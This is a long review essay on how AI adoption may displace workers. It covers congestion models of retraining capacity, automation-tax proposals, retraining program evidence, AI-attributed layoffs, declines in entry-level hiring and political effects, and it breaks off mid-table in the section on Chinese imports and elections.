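U is the number of people still adjusting, Z is the most people the system can handle in a year, and ρ is the rate at which people would finish adjusting without crowding. Levy Yeyati uses records from a federal training program to set ρ at 1.26 a year, which implies that adjusting would take nine and a half months on average.

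Crowding depends on x = ρU/Z. Each worker's completion rate, M/U, equals the uncongested rate ρ multiplied by (1 − e^(−x))/x.

Suppose a state can move at most 10,000 displaced workers a year into new jobs. With about 4,000 people in the queue, x is 0.5, and each worker's completion rate is 79 percent of its uncongested level. About 3,900 people finish per year, after an average of 12 months. With about 16,000 people in the queue, x is 2, and the completion rate falls to 43 percent of its uncongested level. The queue is four times as long, but only about 8,600 people finish per year, and the average time rises to 22 months. Longer unemployment tends to come with larger earnings losses.

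Each displaced worker who joins a crowded queue for new work lengthens the wait for the others. Levy Yeyati estimates that one more displacement at the peak of the slower path costs other displaced workers the equivalent of 1.29 years of average earnings, slightly more than the 1.22 years lost in the displaced worker's own transition. If the displacement happened five years later, the cost to others would be 0.46 years, partly because of discounting. An employer deciding when to automate does not bear the loss to other workers, so it may go ahead at the peak even when waiting would be better for society.

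The model leaves out people who lose jobs for other reasons, although many of them need the same training places and openings. Suppose both groups share the paper's reference capacity of 4.2 million people a year, the queue settles at a constant length, and nobody gives up. The 2.5 million Americans now displaced annually would alone reduce the completion rate to about 66 percent of its uncongested level. Adding the 1.5 million a year in Goldman's forecast would reduce it to 31 percent and more than double the time people spend in the queue. With twice the capacity, the same addition would lower the rate only from 84 to 74 percent.

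A large ordinary flow of job losses therefore does not prove that the economy can handle more. The harm from additional losses depends on how much spare capacity is left, which the size of the flow does not measure.

### When workers stop looking

A longer queue makes waiting less worthwhile because the new job starts later. The job may also pay less if many retrained workers enter the same occupations at once. Workers in the model compare waiting with an alternative such as disability benefits or early retirement. They get a chance to take the alternative about once every 3.4 years on average, and they leave the labor force if it is worth more to them than waiting.

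Levy Yeyati estimates how strongly people respond using research on unemployment benefits around the Great Recession. Among people unemployed for at least 26 weeks, about 9.3 percent left the labor force each month. Ten additional weeks of benefits lowered that rate by about half a percentage point.

The 8 percent exit rate on the slower path is an input to the model, taken from the government's January 2024 survey of displaced workers. In that survey, the rate ranged from about 4 percent for people aged 20 to 34 to 18 percent for those aged 55 to 67. The survey is a snapshot, so some people counted as exits may work again. The model predicts that the rate would rise to 26 percent if adoption sped up. With half the capacity, it would rise from 24 percent on the slower path to 45 percent on the faster one.

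The uncongested speed may be too slow for typical displaced workers, since it comes from people in formal training. At that speed, fewer than half would finish within six months, even without crowding. Fallick and colleagues found that most people who left sharply shrinking firms in 2005 had a new employer within six months. If most people can change jobs without retraining, the number of openings matters more than the number of training places.

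### The productivity gain that would justify going faster

Faster adoption also raises productivity sooner, which could outweigh the harm. *Too Fast to Adjust* calculates how much AI would have to raise labor productivity, between the start of the transition and full adoption, for the two paths to be equally good. For market output, the break-even gain is 12 percent. About 8 points of that offset the production lost when people leave the labor force, and about 4 offset time spent in the queue.

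The break-even gain for welfare is 7.2 percent, because time outside work has some value. The calculation values that time at 58 percent of forgone earnings, a figure from an experiment with job applicants. If the time were valued at 30 percent of forgone earnings, the break-even gain would be 9.5 percent.

The share of work that AI eventually takes over matters more. The gain needed to break even on welfare is 3.8 percent if AI takes over a quarter of work, and 9.9 percent if it takes over 45 percent. Halving capacity raises the break-even gain to 9 percent, but at still lower capacity the figure falls again, because so many workers, even on the slower path, give up that going faster adds less harm.

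Levy Yeyati compares these thresholds with productivity gains of about 4 and 9 percent, based on OECD scenarios from 2024. At the reference capacity, a 9 percent gain would justify the faster path judged by welfare but not by output, and a 4 percent gain would not justify it by either measure. AI has improved greatly since 2024, so the eventual gain could be larger. But more capable AI would probably also take over more work, which would raise the thresholds.

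The welfare measure gives a dollar the same weight whoever receives it, so a small gain for most people can outweigh severe losses for a minority. Passing the test would not mean that displaced workers came out ahead.

### Workers who cannot borrow

Automation can also be too fast because displaced workers run short of money. In *Inefficient Automation*, Beraja and Zorzi (2024) modeled workers who take time to change occupations and cannot borrow while they do.

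Suppose a machinist loses her job to automation, earns $20,000 this year while she retrains, and will earn $40,000 next year. She wants to borrow against next year's pay, but no bank will lend to her. An extra dollar now might be worth twice as much to her as a dollar next year. Her former employer can borrow at 2 percent, so a dollar now is worth only as much to it as $1.02 next year. Delaying automation a little could cost the employer less than the delay is worth to her, but the employer has no reason to consider her shortage of cash.

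This makes automation inefficiently fast, even from the viewpoint of a government that does not care about inequality. Beraja and Zorzi fitted their model to the decline of routine occupations in the United States since 1980. Without intervention, automation in the model takes 16 years to get halfway to its final level. The best policy extends that to 22 years through a tax on automation that starts at about 5 percent, rises to around 7 percent over a decade and then fades to zero.

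The policy benefits workers in the automated occupations as much as a 0.8 percent rise in consumption would. Other workers lose 0.19 percent and new generations lose 0.08 percent, so the overall gain is 0.2 percent. In a 2022 working paper, Beraja and Zorzi put the gain at 4 percent, which suggests its size depends heavily on the details of the model. The case for slowing automation could be stronger for AI, because they found larger gains when wages in automated and other occupations diverged faster than they had since 1980.

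Cash could also help, but the government would have to pay affected workers an average of about $19,000 each, or $1.1 trillion in total, to benefit them as much as the tax does. Congress budgeted $551 million in 2022 for Trade Adjustment Assistance, which includes similar wage supplements. Cash would let displaced workers wait longer for a suitable job, but would not by itself create the openings or training places that are scarce in Levy Yeyati's model.

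### AI systems as job applicants

The third bottleneck is the number of vacancies. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (Fofanah, 2026) simulates a labor market with 300 people and 25 firms, in which AI systems apply for the same jobs as people. An AI system can apply to five firms each period, while a person finds about one opening. Firms hire the cheapest applicant who can do the job, and add positions when they expect the extra sales to cover the cost.

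Whether AI increases or reduces the number of workers needed depends mainly on the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1 percent. A software firm can use AI and still need more people if lower prices lead customers to order much more software. If cheaper bookkeeping attracts few new clients, AI is more likely to replace the bookkeepers.

When AI cost 70 percent of a human wage, its arrival raised unemployment by 7.2 percentage points at an elasticity of 1.5, by 4.1 points at 2, and by 0.3 points at 8, where the increase was too small to distinguish from zero. AI eventually held about a third of the jobs in every case, but at high elasticities firms grew enough to employ nearly as many people as before. In a version where firms could not add positions, unemployment rose by 23.7 points.

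Unemployment rose more when AI was expensive. With AI at 70 percent of the human wage, firms expanded, and about 94 percent of the people they dismissed found work again at some point. When AI cost as much as a person, firms had no reason to dismiss anyone, but they also grew less. AI systems still filled many of the vacancies, so unemployment rose by 9.2 points without any layoffs.

Fofanah cautions that the numbers do not describe real markets. In the simulation, wages never adjust, and the supply of AI applicants is practically unlimited. Even without AI, the simulated firms have only about 250 positions for 300 people. The simulation also covers only demand elasticities above 1, which leaves out products whose sales barely respond to price, where AI would presumably displace more people.

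### If AI also shrinks the occupations workers move into

*Too Fast to Adjust* (Levy Yeyati) and *Inefficient Automation* (Beraja and Zorzi) both assume that displaced workers can move into work that is fairly safe from automation. In the first, retrained workers enter a separate part of the economy. This part can include firms that have already adopted AI, but further automation does not reduce their demand for labor. In the second, firms can automate only one of two occupations, and wages rise in the other because the two kinds of work complement each other.

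These assumptions may fit office workers facing AI less well than they fit telephone operators, who could become typists or waitresses. A claims processor might retrain as a bookkeeper, and then AI might take over bookkeeping too. Capacity would then fall just as more people needed it. In the earlier state example, with 4,000 people in the queue, halving capacity from 10,000 to 5,000 people a year would lower each worker's completion rate from 79 to 63 percent of its uncongested level.

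Some people would also lose their jobs to AI more than once. Suppose 26 percent of the people in the queue give up each time, and a quarter of those who find new work later lose it to AI. About 32 percent would then eventually leave the labor force. The true figure would probably be higher, because returning workers would lengthen the queue for everyone.

In *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, Manning and Aguirre (2026) identify a group for whom this could matter most: workers with high AI exposure and low adaptive capacity, meaning few resources for coping with job loss, such as savings or transferable skills. They estimate that this group includes 3.3 million US workers, or 2.5 percent of those they studied. Many of them have clerical or administrative support jobs, and the similar jobs they might apply for are often exposed to AI too.

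The separation between sectors can also make Levy Yeyati's results too pessimistic. Automation in the model does not raise demand for labor in the receiving occupations, so wages there fall as people arrive. By the model's formula, those wages end up about 22 percent below where they started on the slower path and 18 percent below on the faster one, before counting any general gain from higher productivity. If AI made the economy richer and people spent more on care, repairs or restaurants, wages in those fields could fall much less.

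Wages end up higher on the faster path because more people have given up looking for work, so fewer compete for the remaining jobs. Someone who looked only at the final wages of employed people could conclude that faster adoption had been better for workers.

### Growth, new tasks, slow adoption and monetary policy

New kinds of work could absorb some of the people whom AI displaces, but whether the jobs arrive in time matters more to those people than how many eventually appear. The February 2026 version of *Too Fast to Adjust* includes an extension in which new tasks appear at their own pace. The transition resembles the more hopeful long-run accounts of automation if the tasks appear fast enough, but many workers may already have left the labor force if they arrive years after the job losses.

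Slow or limited adoption would help more directly, since peak displacement is proportional to both the speed of adoption and the share of work that AI takes over. At the slower speed, displacement would peak at about 1.2 million workers a year if AI took over 10 percent of work, compared with 4.2 million if it took over 35 percent. The model also counts every automated job as a displaced person. In practice, employers would make some of the cuts by hiring fewer people, which would shorten the queue of displaced workers but leave fewer openings for people looking for a first job.

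AI adoption has been slow but may speed up. *Too Fast to Adjust* notes that firms have mostly added AI tools to their existing ways of working, and that the larger changes may come when they reorganize around the technology. When Ford rebuilt its Highland Park plant around the moving assembly line in 1913 and 1914, output per worker tripled within 18 months. Annual staff turnover reached 370 percent, a sign of a difficult transition rather than a labor market that was coping well, and Ford responded by more than doubling wages.

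None of the three models includes a central bank. Interest rate cuts could help the economy absorb displaced workers by encouraging employers to hire, though they cannot restore demand for a particular skill. They also take time to affect hiring, so they would probably help less in a four-year transition than in a fifteen-year one.

### What retraining programs have achieved

Trade Adjustment Assistance pays for training and extends unemployment benefits for workers displaced by trade. Hyman (2018), in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, followed about 300,000 people to measure the program's effects. The study relied on the chance assignment of applications to government investigators, some of whom approved many more than others, so similar workers had different odds of getting help for reasons unrelated to their ability.

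Workers who used the program gave up about $10,000 in earnings while they trained. Ten years later, they had earned about $50,000 more in total than similar workers who did not retrain, but by then their annual earnings were no longer higher. Counting the program's costs, Hyman estimated a yearly return of 0 to 9 percent and considered this a lower bound. In areas with high unemployment, the program also made people more likely to change industries and move to another commuting zone.

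Hyman attributes the fading advantage to skills that became obsolete. The jobs trainees most often prepared for included computer operator, office clerk, transcribing-machine operator, medical assistant and nursing aide. The fading would fit a program that moved factory workers into office jobs just before technology changed those jobs too, although Hyman does not test this directly. An earlier evaluation found little benefit from the program, but it followed participants for only four years, during and after the financial crisis. It also found that only 25 to 45 percent of workers offered help took it.

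In *How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?*, Hyman, Lahey and colleagues (2025) studied people who trained through the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act, the main federal law that funds job training. They matched each trainee with a similar person who received only job-search help. In the three quarters after the program, trainees from occupations with high AI exposure earned about $1,470 more per quarter than their matches. Those who trained for another AI-exposed occupation gained about $1,040 per quarter.

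In a later version with data up to 2024, Hyman and colleagues found that the gain for workers from highly exposed occupations rose from about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 to $3,000 between 2022 and 2024. They attribute the increase mainly to moves into less exposed work. This is good evidence that many AI-exposed workers can retrain, but it also shows how much they depend on having less exposed occupations to enter.

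The results have other limits. Caseworkers help decide who gets training, so they may choose people who would have done better anyway. The main sample in the August 2025 version includes only people who had earnings in every quarter studied, although adding the others barely changed the estimates. The gains were concentrated in years when employers were short of workers. That fits a congestion model, in which people move faster when they have few competitors. But Hyman and colleagues cite a review of more than 200 evaluations that suggests such programs work better in weak labor markets.

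Jacobs and Canedy (2026), in *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?*, reach a less hopeful conclusion about the same federal system. Only about 5 percent of participants received any training. Among participants with records of work before and after the program, 45 percent returned to their old industry and 27 percent to their old occupation. Few moved into work that was less routine, and so less exposed to earlier kinds of automation. Employer-led programs, especially apprenticeships, had the best results, but apprenticeships made up just 2 percent of the training in 2023–24. Jacobs and Canedy warn that there may not be enough secure, well-paid jobs for people to retrain for.

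None of these studies measures Z, the capacity in Levy Yeyati's model. They estimate what training does for the relatively few people who get it, and returns could fall if many times more people trained for the same occupations. According to *Too Fast to Adjust*, about 37,000 dislocated workers received training under the act in the 2024 program year. At the peak of the slower path, AI would displace 4.2 million people a year, so the program would have to grow more than a hundredfold to train them all.

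## Job losses and hiring since generative AI arrived

So far, AI has displaced far fewer people than the models of rapid automation assume. US employers have attributed about 13,000 job cuts a month to AI in 2026, and Goldman Sachs estimated a net loss from AI of about 16,000 jobs a month over the year to early 2026. The most worrying evidence is that employers seem to be hiring fewer young workers in occupations where AI can do much of the work, although economists disagree about how much of the decline is due to AI.

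### Layoffs that employers attribute to AI

In November 2026, employers announced 75,321 job cuts and cited AI for 20,992 of them, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas figures reported in Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026). That brought the number attributed to AI to 142,393 for the year, or 21 percent of all announced cuts, and to 214,218 since 2023. The monthly average for AI-attributed cuts in 2026 is about 0.8 percent of total monthly layoffs.

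The monthly count of AI layoffs is erratic. It reached 38,579 in May and fell to 1,265 in October, before the November jump. The average was about 16,000 a month through July, but three quiet months lowered it to 13,000. Projecting from May alone would have given nearly half a million layoffs a year, although October's count could have suggested that AI layoffs were ending.

Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *August 2026 Challenger Report* (2026) sorts job cuts by employers' stated reasons into 26 categories, including AI, bankruptcy and a cattle shortage. The categories add up to the total number of cuts, so each cut is counted under only one reason, although a layoff often has several. If an insurer dismisses 500 people because sales are weak and software can now handle some claims, the table cannot show that both reasons mattered.

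The count may overstate how many job cuts AI caused. Some employers may be blaming AI to please investors, as Oxford Economics suspected. Others cut staff to pay for AI. Andy Challenger, an executive at Challenger, Gray & Christmas, said in April that the money for those roles was going to AI, whether or not AI was taking over the work.

Announced cuts also do not always happen, and some take years. Procter & Gamble plans to shrink its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 percent by 2030 and named AI among the reasons. Challenger records the full announced figure even when an employer spreads the cuts over several years. Part of November's increase may therefore be jobs that will disappear gradually until 2030. Ohio, where Procter & Gamble is based, had 15,790 announced cuts that month, up from 1,380 a year earlier (Blumenfeld, 2026, *Challenger Report*).

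The count could also be too low. Through August, employers attributed 73,649 cuts to restructuring and 35,873 to cost-cutting, and some of those could involve work that AI now does. The count also leaves out any reduction in hiring. Goldman Sachs's own count of layoffs attributed to AI reached 208,000 between May 2023 and October 2026, according to Lichtenberg's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). Challenger's total at that point was about 193,000. The two totals are close, but both depend on what companies choose to disclose, so their agreement does not make the stated reasons more reliable.

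The November announcements suggest that AI layoffs are spreading beyond technology companies. Insurers announced 5,711 cuts, their highest monthly total on record, and Allstate cited AI as a factor in its cuts. But total announced cuts from January to November were 41 percent lower than in the same months of 2025. Elena Magrini, an economist at the labor-data firm Lightcast, told *Human Resources Director* that the data do not show AI replacing workers in large numbers.

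### Goldman's estimate of jobs lost and gained

Goldman economist Elsie Peng tried to estimate AI's effect without relying on employers' explanations. She scored occupations on how easily AI could replace workers and how much it could augment them, by doing some tasks while people still supply judgment or physical presence. Insurance claims clerks and bill collectors scored high on substitution risk, while construction managers and judges scored high on potential for augmentation. She then used regression to infer how these differences had affected employment.

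Peng estimated that over the previous year AI had eliminated about 25,000 jobs a month through substitution and added about 9,000 a month through augmentation, according to Lichtenberg's *AI is cutting 16,000 U.S. jobs a month* (2026). The net loss was therefore 16,000 a month, or about 190,000 over the year. That is roughly 0.1 percent of American workers, in line with Peng's estimate that AI raised the unemployment rate by 0.1 percentage point.

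A net loss of 16,000 jobs a month to AI equals about 1 percent of monthly layoffs. But employers added an average of 9,700 jobs a month in 2025, so job growth that year might have been more than twice as fast without the AI losses.

Goldman Sachs' *The Jobs AI Is Likely to Boost* (2026) cautions that the true effect is probably smaller than its estimate, which does not fully count data-center construction or the spending that comes from higher productivity. *Gen Z is losing the most in the AI economy* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman's estimate of the monthly net job loss had fallen to about 11,000 by June, mainly because of construction. By December, Goldman put construction employment linked to data centers 319,000 above its normal trend since 2022.

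Many of those jobs will end when the buildings are finished. One industry group estimates that the boom will create 4.7 million temporary construction jobs but only about 697,000 permanent jobs running the centers. The gains also go mostly to electricians and other building workers. A customer service representative in Tampa cannot easily take an electrician's job in rural Louisiana, so combining the gains and losses gives a fair picture of total employment but obscures who is worse off.

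Regression estimates like Peng's have another weakness. If something besides AI, such as a fall in demand after the pandemic hiring boom, hurt the occupations with high substitution scores, the method could attribute some of those losses to AI. Most research on young workers has the same problem.

### The payroll evidence on young workers

The best-known study of AI's effect on entry-level employment is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025) by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University. It uses monthly records from ADP, the largest US payroll company, which show how many people of each age work in each occupation at each firm. The researchers divided occupations into five groups by AI exposure and tracked employment from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

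Employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 fell by nearly 20 percent from its peak in late 2022. Older developers did not suffer the same decline. Customer service had a similar pattern. In jobs less exposed to AI, such as home health care, employment kept growing for young workers as well as older ones.

Firms that employ many software developers might simply have had a bad few years. To deal with this, the researchers compared occupations within the same firm:

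log E[yᵢⱼₜ] = αᵢⱼ + βᵢₜ + γⱼₜ

Here yᵢⱼₜ is the number of workers aged 22 to 25 whom firm i employs in exposure group j in month t. The term αᵢⱼ captures the firm's usual staffing in that group, and βᵢₜ captures anything that changes its employment of young workers across all exposure groups, such as losing a big client. The remaining term, γⱼₜ, is the change associated with the exposure group itself.

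Suppose an insurer has 100 young claims processors and 100 young field inspectors. If it loses business and cuts both groups to 90, βᵢₜ captures the entire decline because the change is shared across the firm. If it instead keeps all 100 inspectors but has only 84 processors, γⱼₜ captures the 16 percent gap between the two groups.

In the November 2025 version of the paper, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 16 percent relative to the least exposed. The first version, from August 2025, put the decline at 13 percent. The decline was concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks rather than to assist with them. Pay changed little, which suggests that employers adjusted by employing fewer young people instead of paying them less.

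The 16 percent figure compares the size of two groups. It does not mean that one in six young workers in exposed occupations was laid off. Membership in these groups changes constantly as people turn 26 or leave school, so employers can shrink a group quickly just by hiring fewer people into it.

### Whether AI caused the decline

Google economists Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet argue in *Looking for the Ladder* (2026) that the timing of the hiring decline does not fit AI as the cause. Job postings in occupations exposed to AI began to fall in the spring of 2022, about half a year before ChatGPT was released. The Federal Reserve had started raising interest rates in March of that year. They argue that employers in exposed fields are especially sensitive to higher rates, so postings in these occupations would have fallen even without AI.

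This is a strong objection to claims that AI caused the whole decline, since a product cannot reduce hiring before its release. It explains the gap within firms less well. Higher interest rates would affect a company's developers and receptionists together, and the payroll study removes changes that all of a firm's young workers share. But rates could still contribute to the gap if companies respond by canceling long-term projects, which would hurt junior developers more than junior receptionists. The Federal Reserve began lowering rates in September 2024, so a continuing decline would count against this explanation, though lower rates take time to affect hiring.

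In *AI and Jobs* (2025), Sarah Eckhardt and Nathan Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group used several measures of exposure to AI and the government's monthly household survey to compare changes in unemployment. They found that unemployment had risen less among the most exposed workers than among the least exposed. Exposed workers were not leaving the labor force or moving to less exposed occupations in greater numbers either. This agrees with the Budget Lab's finding that the overall mix of occupations has changed only slightly faster than usual.

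The unemployment result and the payroll result can both be right. The household survey classifies unemployed people by their last job, so a graduate who has never worked belongs to no exposure group. If AI mainly keeps people from getting a first job, comparisons of unemployment by occupation will miss much of the effect. Workers under 26 are also a small part of most occupations, so even a sharp decline among them barely changes the average.

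Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of Anthropic, which sells AI systems, found evidence for this explanation in *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026). Unemployment did not rise systematically among highly exposed workers after late 2022. But people aged 22 to 25 started jobs in exposed occupations at a rate about 14 percent lower than in 2022, with no such fall among older workers. That estimate was barely statistically significant, so it supports the payroll study only tentatively.

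More recent data from Goldman are mixed. In occupations that AI could most easily take over, the unemployment gap between workers under 30 and those aged 31 to 50 is wider than it was before the pandemic. In June, the unemployment rate for young technology workers was back in line with that of the whole technology workforce, but by December it was higher again. PYMNTS's *Goldman Finds Entry-Level Workers More Vulnerable to AI Displacement* quotes the bank's conclusion that the effects on hiring are visible but "limited to a narrow set of industries and workers".

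Together, the studies make it likely that AI has reduced entry-level hiring in a few occupations, especially software development and customer service. They do not show how much of the 16 percent gap AI caused. Interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom probably account for a substantial part of it.

### How hiring can fall while turnover looks calm

Reduced hiring can even make turnover figures look better. Suppose a consulting firm employs 100 junior analysts, and half of them leave each year. If AI takes over some of the research and the firm hires 20 replacements instead of 50, it has 70 analysts after a year. Half of those 70 leave in the second year, so separations fall from 50 to 35. The firm looks more stable by that measure, although it hired 30 fewer graduates in the first year alone.

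Such losses would barely show in national hiring data either. If all 25,000 jobs a month in Goldman's substitution estimate disappeared through reduced hiring, monthly hires would fall by about 0.5 percent from 5.4 million. Over a year, though, the loss would be 300,000 positions, equal to about 15 percent of the roughly two million Americans who earn a bachelor's degree annually. In practice it would be spread across workers of different ages and education levels, but far fewer people compete for a first job than change jobs.

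Some direct evidence links AI adoption to slower hiring. In *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (2025), Guy Lichtinger and Seyed Hosseini used résumés and job postings covering about 285,000 US firms. They counted a firm as an AI adopter if it had advertised for people to integrate generative AI into its business. After adoption, junior employment at these firms fell relative to other firms, while senior employment changed little. The decline came mainly from slower hiring, with no comparable rise in departures.

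Firms that advertise for AI specialists may differ from others in ways that also affect junior hiring, such as having expanded too fast in 2021. But Goldman found a similar pattern among companies whose executives had discussed AI in connection with their workforce when speaking to investors. These companies cut job openings more sharply than others, although Goldman found no relationship between AI exposure and employment in the economy as a whole (Fortune, 2025). *The U.S. labor market is healthier now than when ChatGPT launched* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports a Goldman estimate that job openings, relative to their 2019 level, were 12 percent lower for each standard deviation of additional exposure to AI substitution. Some of that difference may have arisen before ChatGPT, because the comparison starts in 2019.

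Slower hiring harms people who already have jobs less than layoffs would, which matters a great deal to many older workers. But it makes any layoffs that do happen more damaging. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*, reports that people displaced by AI take about five weeks longer to find work, with those aged 35 and over hit hardest. Goldman found a similar delay of a month for workers displaced by earlier technologies. People displaced by AI also tend to move into jobs that are exposed to AI, so some could be displaced again.

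Young people are more likely to miss out on being hired, while experienced workers seem to lose more if they are dismissed. The evidence that AI hurts the young most is therefore compatible with the evidence that it hurts older workers most.

### What a poor start to a career costs

Nobody yet knows how people who failed to find an entry-level job in 2024 or 2025 will be doing in ten years. The closest evidence comes from people who finished college during recessions.

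*The long-term labor market consequences of graduating from college in a bad economy* (Kahn, 2010) followed white American men who graduated between 1979 and 1989. For each percentage point by which national unemployment was higher when they graduated, their wages were initially 6 to 7 percent lower and still about 2.5 percent lower fifteen years later. Men who graduated when unemployment was higher also ended up in lower-level occupations.

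Philip Oreopoulos, Till von Wachter and Andrew Heisz found a smaller, shorter-lived effect in *The Short- and Long-Term Career Effects of Graduating in a Recession* (2012), which used records for a much larger group of Canadian men. A typical recession reduced graduates' earnings by about 9 percent at first. The loss halved within five years and disappeared after about ten.

For a graduate who would otherwise earn $50,000, a 9 percent loss is $4,500 in the first year. If the loss shrinks steadily to zero over ten years, it totals a little over $20,000, or less than half a year's pay. That is much less than the 1.4 years of pay that a long-tenured worker typically loses after a mass layoff when unemployment is low. But a fall in hiring can affect an entire graduating class, and these losses still meet the five-year threshold for lasting harm.

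The Canadian graduates had started at lower-paying employers and recovered mainly by moving to better ones. Those from more advantaged backgrounds moved quickly, while others could suffer permanent losses. Recovery therefore depended on better employers hiring again.

The effects of AI could be worse than those of a recession, mainly because entry-level hiring may not recover. Companies resume hiring junior accountants when a recession ends, but they may not if AI does much of the work junior accountants used to do. People who can't get a first job could then lack the experience they need for a second, even while employers still want senior staff.

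In other ways a recession is worse. It reduces hiring in nearly every field at once, whereas a graduate who cannot find work as a programmer in 2026 can still apply to hospitals or construction firms. Students who enter college in 2027 also have several years to avoid a shrinking occupation, though recent computer science graduates don't have that time.

### Which exposed workers could cope with losing a job

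Manning and Aguirre measured adaptive capacity for 356 occupations that cover about 96 percent of the US workforce. They combined four measures: how much savings workers could use quickly, how well their skills transfer to other occupations, how old they are, and how densely populated their area is.

Savings let people wait for a suitable job instead of taking the first one available. Transferable skills give them more occupations to choose from, and a large city usually has more openings. Workers over 55 tend to lose more when displaced.

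Manning and Aguirre found that workers who are more exposed to AI also tend to have more adaptive capacity. Of the 37.1 million people in the most exposed quarter of the workforce, 26.5 million work in occupations with above-median capacity. Lawyers, software developers and financial managers are highly exposed, but they usually have savings, live near many employers and can do several kinds of work. This is a good reason to expect AI displacement to do less harm per person than factory closures did.

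The other 10.6 million have below-median capacity. Of these, 6.1 million, or 4.2 percent of the workers studied, are in occupations with both high exposure and low capacity. Most have clerical or administrative jobs, and about 86 percent are women. Another version of the estimate, mentioned in the previous section, is 3.3 million, so the size of this group evidently depends on the method. Even the smaller number is three times the 1.1 million long-tenured workers displaced in an average recent year.

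These scores describe occupations rather than individual workers, so some of the 26.5 million would surely fare badly. A 60-year-old programmer with large debts in a small town would count as having high capacity, and a 28-year-old receptionist with a nursing qualification as having little.

The index also measures resources that helped people cope with earlier kinds of job loss. Research by Dimitris Papanikolaou, an economist at Northwestern University, gives some reason to doubt that high pay and experience will help as much with AI. In *Technology and Labor Displacement*, he, Leonid Kogan and colleagues linked the text of patents to workers' earnings records. They found that labor-replacing technologies reduced earnings for all kinds of workers. Technologies that made an occupation more productive tended to raise its total employment but still reduced the earnings of older and highly paid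 workers already in it.

The proposed explanation is that expertise is tied to a particular generation of technology. An experienced accountant may earn $120,000 partly because she knows a complicated system well. If AI makes that system obsolete, accounting could grow while she becomes no more valuable to employers than a recent graduate who learned the new tools. Her savings would cushion the loss, but her skills would transfer less well than the index implies. High-capacity workers also have more income to lose because their salaries are higher.

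### Faster progress and slower adoption

Most studies of AI and employment describe the effects of much weaker systems than those now available. The data in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* end in September 2025. The following month, *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of AI agents on real freelance projects, such as design or data work. The best agent produced work at least as good as a human professional's on 2.5 percent of the projects.

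By November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 could complete 41.3 percent of the projects, according to the company's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Two other leading models in the same comparison scored about 21 percent. Agents still fail at most of these projects, and a freelance project is simpler than a job, which also involves dealing with colleagues and deciding what needs doing. But researchers studying a system that completed one project in forty could not have learned much about the effects of one that completes two in five.

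METR, which evaluates AI systems, measures progress by the length of task that a model can complete half the time, with length defined as the time a skilled person would need. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) reported that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months on its largely software tasks. The length was about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks.

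At that pace, the length would grow about tenfold in a year. The trend may not continue, and a system that fails half the time still needs someone to check its work. These tasks also have clearer goals than much office work. The measurements therefore don't reliably show how many jobs AI can do today, but they are a good reason not to assume that job losses will stay at or below their 2025 level.

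Businesses are adopting AI much more slowly than AI is improving. The Census Bureau's business survey found that 25 percent of US establishments used AI in the latest reading before December 2026, up from 19.5 percent about six months earlier. At METR's reported pace, the length of tasks that AI can complete would have more than tripled over those six months. Adoption is above 60 percent in computing and publishing, but adoption growth has slowed among businesses with fewer than ten employees.

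Even these figures probably overstate how much work has changed, because a business that uses AI only to draft advertisements counts as a user. To replace a claims department, an insurer has to connect AI to its records, test it, satisfy regulators and decide who is responsible for mistakes. Those steps could take years and give workers time to adjust. They are the best reason to expect employment effects to stay modest for a while, however capable the models become.

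But slow adoption also means that most of the effects of existing systems have yet to appear. Three-quarters of establishments do not use AI, and businesses have been adopting it faster than they expected. In the spring, 22.7 percent predicted that they would be using it within six months, but the actual share was 25 percent.

Firms have automated routine jobs mostly during recessions, so the state of the economy matters too. According to Lichtenberg, Briggs found that the share of Americans in routine jobs fell sharply in the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020, and never returned to its earlier level.

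Generative AI has so far spread without a recession, so employers may have put off some of the job cuts they could make. A recession could come soon. US payrolls fell by 6,000 in November 2026, when forecasters had expected a gain of 90,000, and the government lowered its figures for September and October by a combined 78,000. One weak month is not a recession, and construction linked to data centers was still growing. If the economy does contract, employers choosing which jobs to cut will have far more capable AI than they had when economists measured its early effects.

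## Political responses to job loss

Job losses can change politics even when they are much smaller than normal churn. Chinese imports caused less than 1 percent of lasting American job losses in the early 2000s, but the places hit hardest later elected more conservative Republicans to Congress. In Europe, researchers have linked both imports and robots to gains for radical-right parties. There is much less evidence that displacement leads to riots or brings down governments, and most of it is historical. On AI, there are many polls and a few experiments, but hardly any evidence from elections.

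"Instability" can mean changed votes, polarization, protest, violence or the breakdown of government. Most research covers votes and polarization, partly because elections happen on a schedule and leave records for every district. Riots are rare, and revolutions are even rarer, so nobody can estimate how many layoffs would cause either.

### Chinese imports and American elections

Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2020), in *Importing Political Polarization?*, measured how politics changed in places that faced different amounts of Chinese competition. As in the earlier research on the China shock, they isolated the import growth that came from changes in China. Their basic equation is

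ΔY = γ + βΔIP + θX + e

ΔY is the change in a political outcome, such as the Republican share of the vote. ΔIP is the growth in China's share of the US market for the kinds of goods local industries make. X covers other local conditions, including earlier voting, race, education and the share of jobs in manufacturing. The constant γ is the change common to all places, and e is the unexplained remainder.

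In a version of this equation for television ratings, β is about 10.5 for Fox News's share of cable news viewing. Import growth was 0.49 points higher in a place at the 75th percentile of exposure than in one at the 25th, so Fox's share rose about 5.2 percentage points more in the more exposed place (10.5 × 0.49). The table shows the same comparison for other outcomes.

| Outcome | Change in the more exposed place, relative to the less exposed one |
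|---|---|
| Fox News share of cable news viewing, 2004–2012 | +5.2 points |
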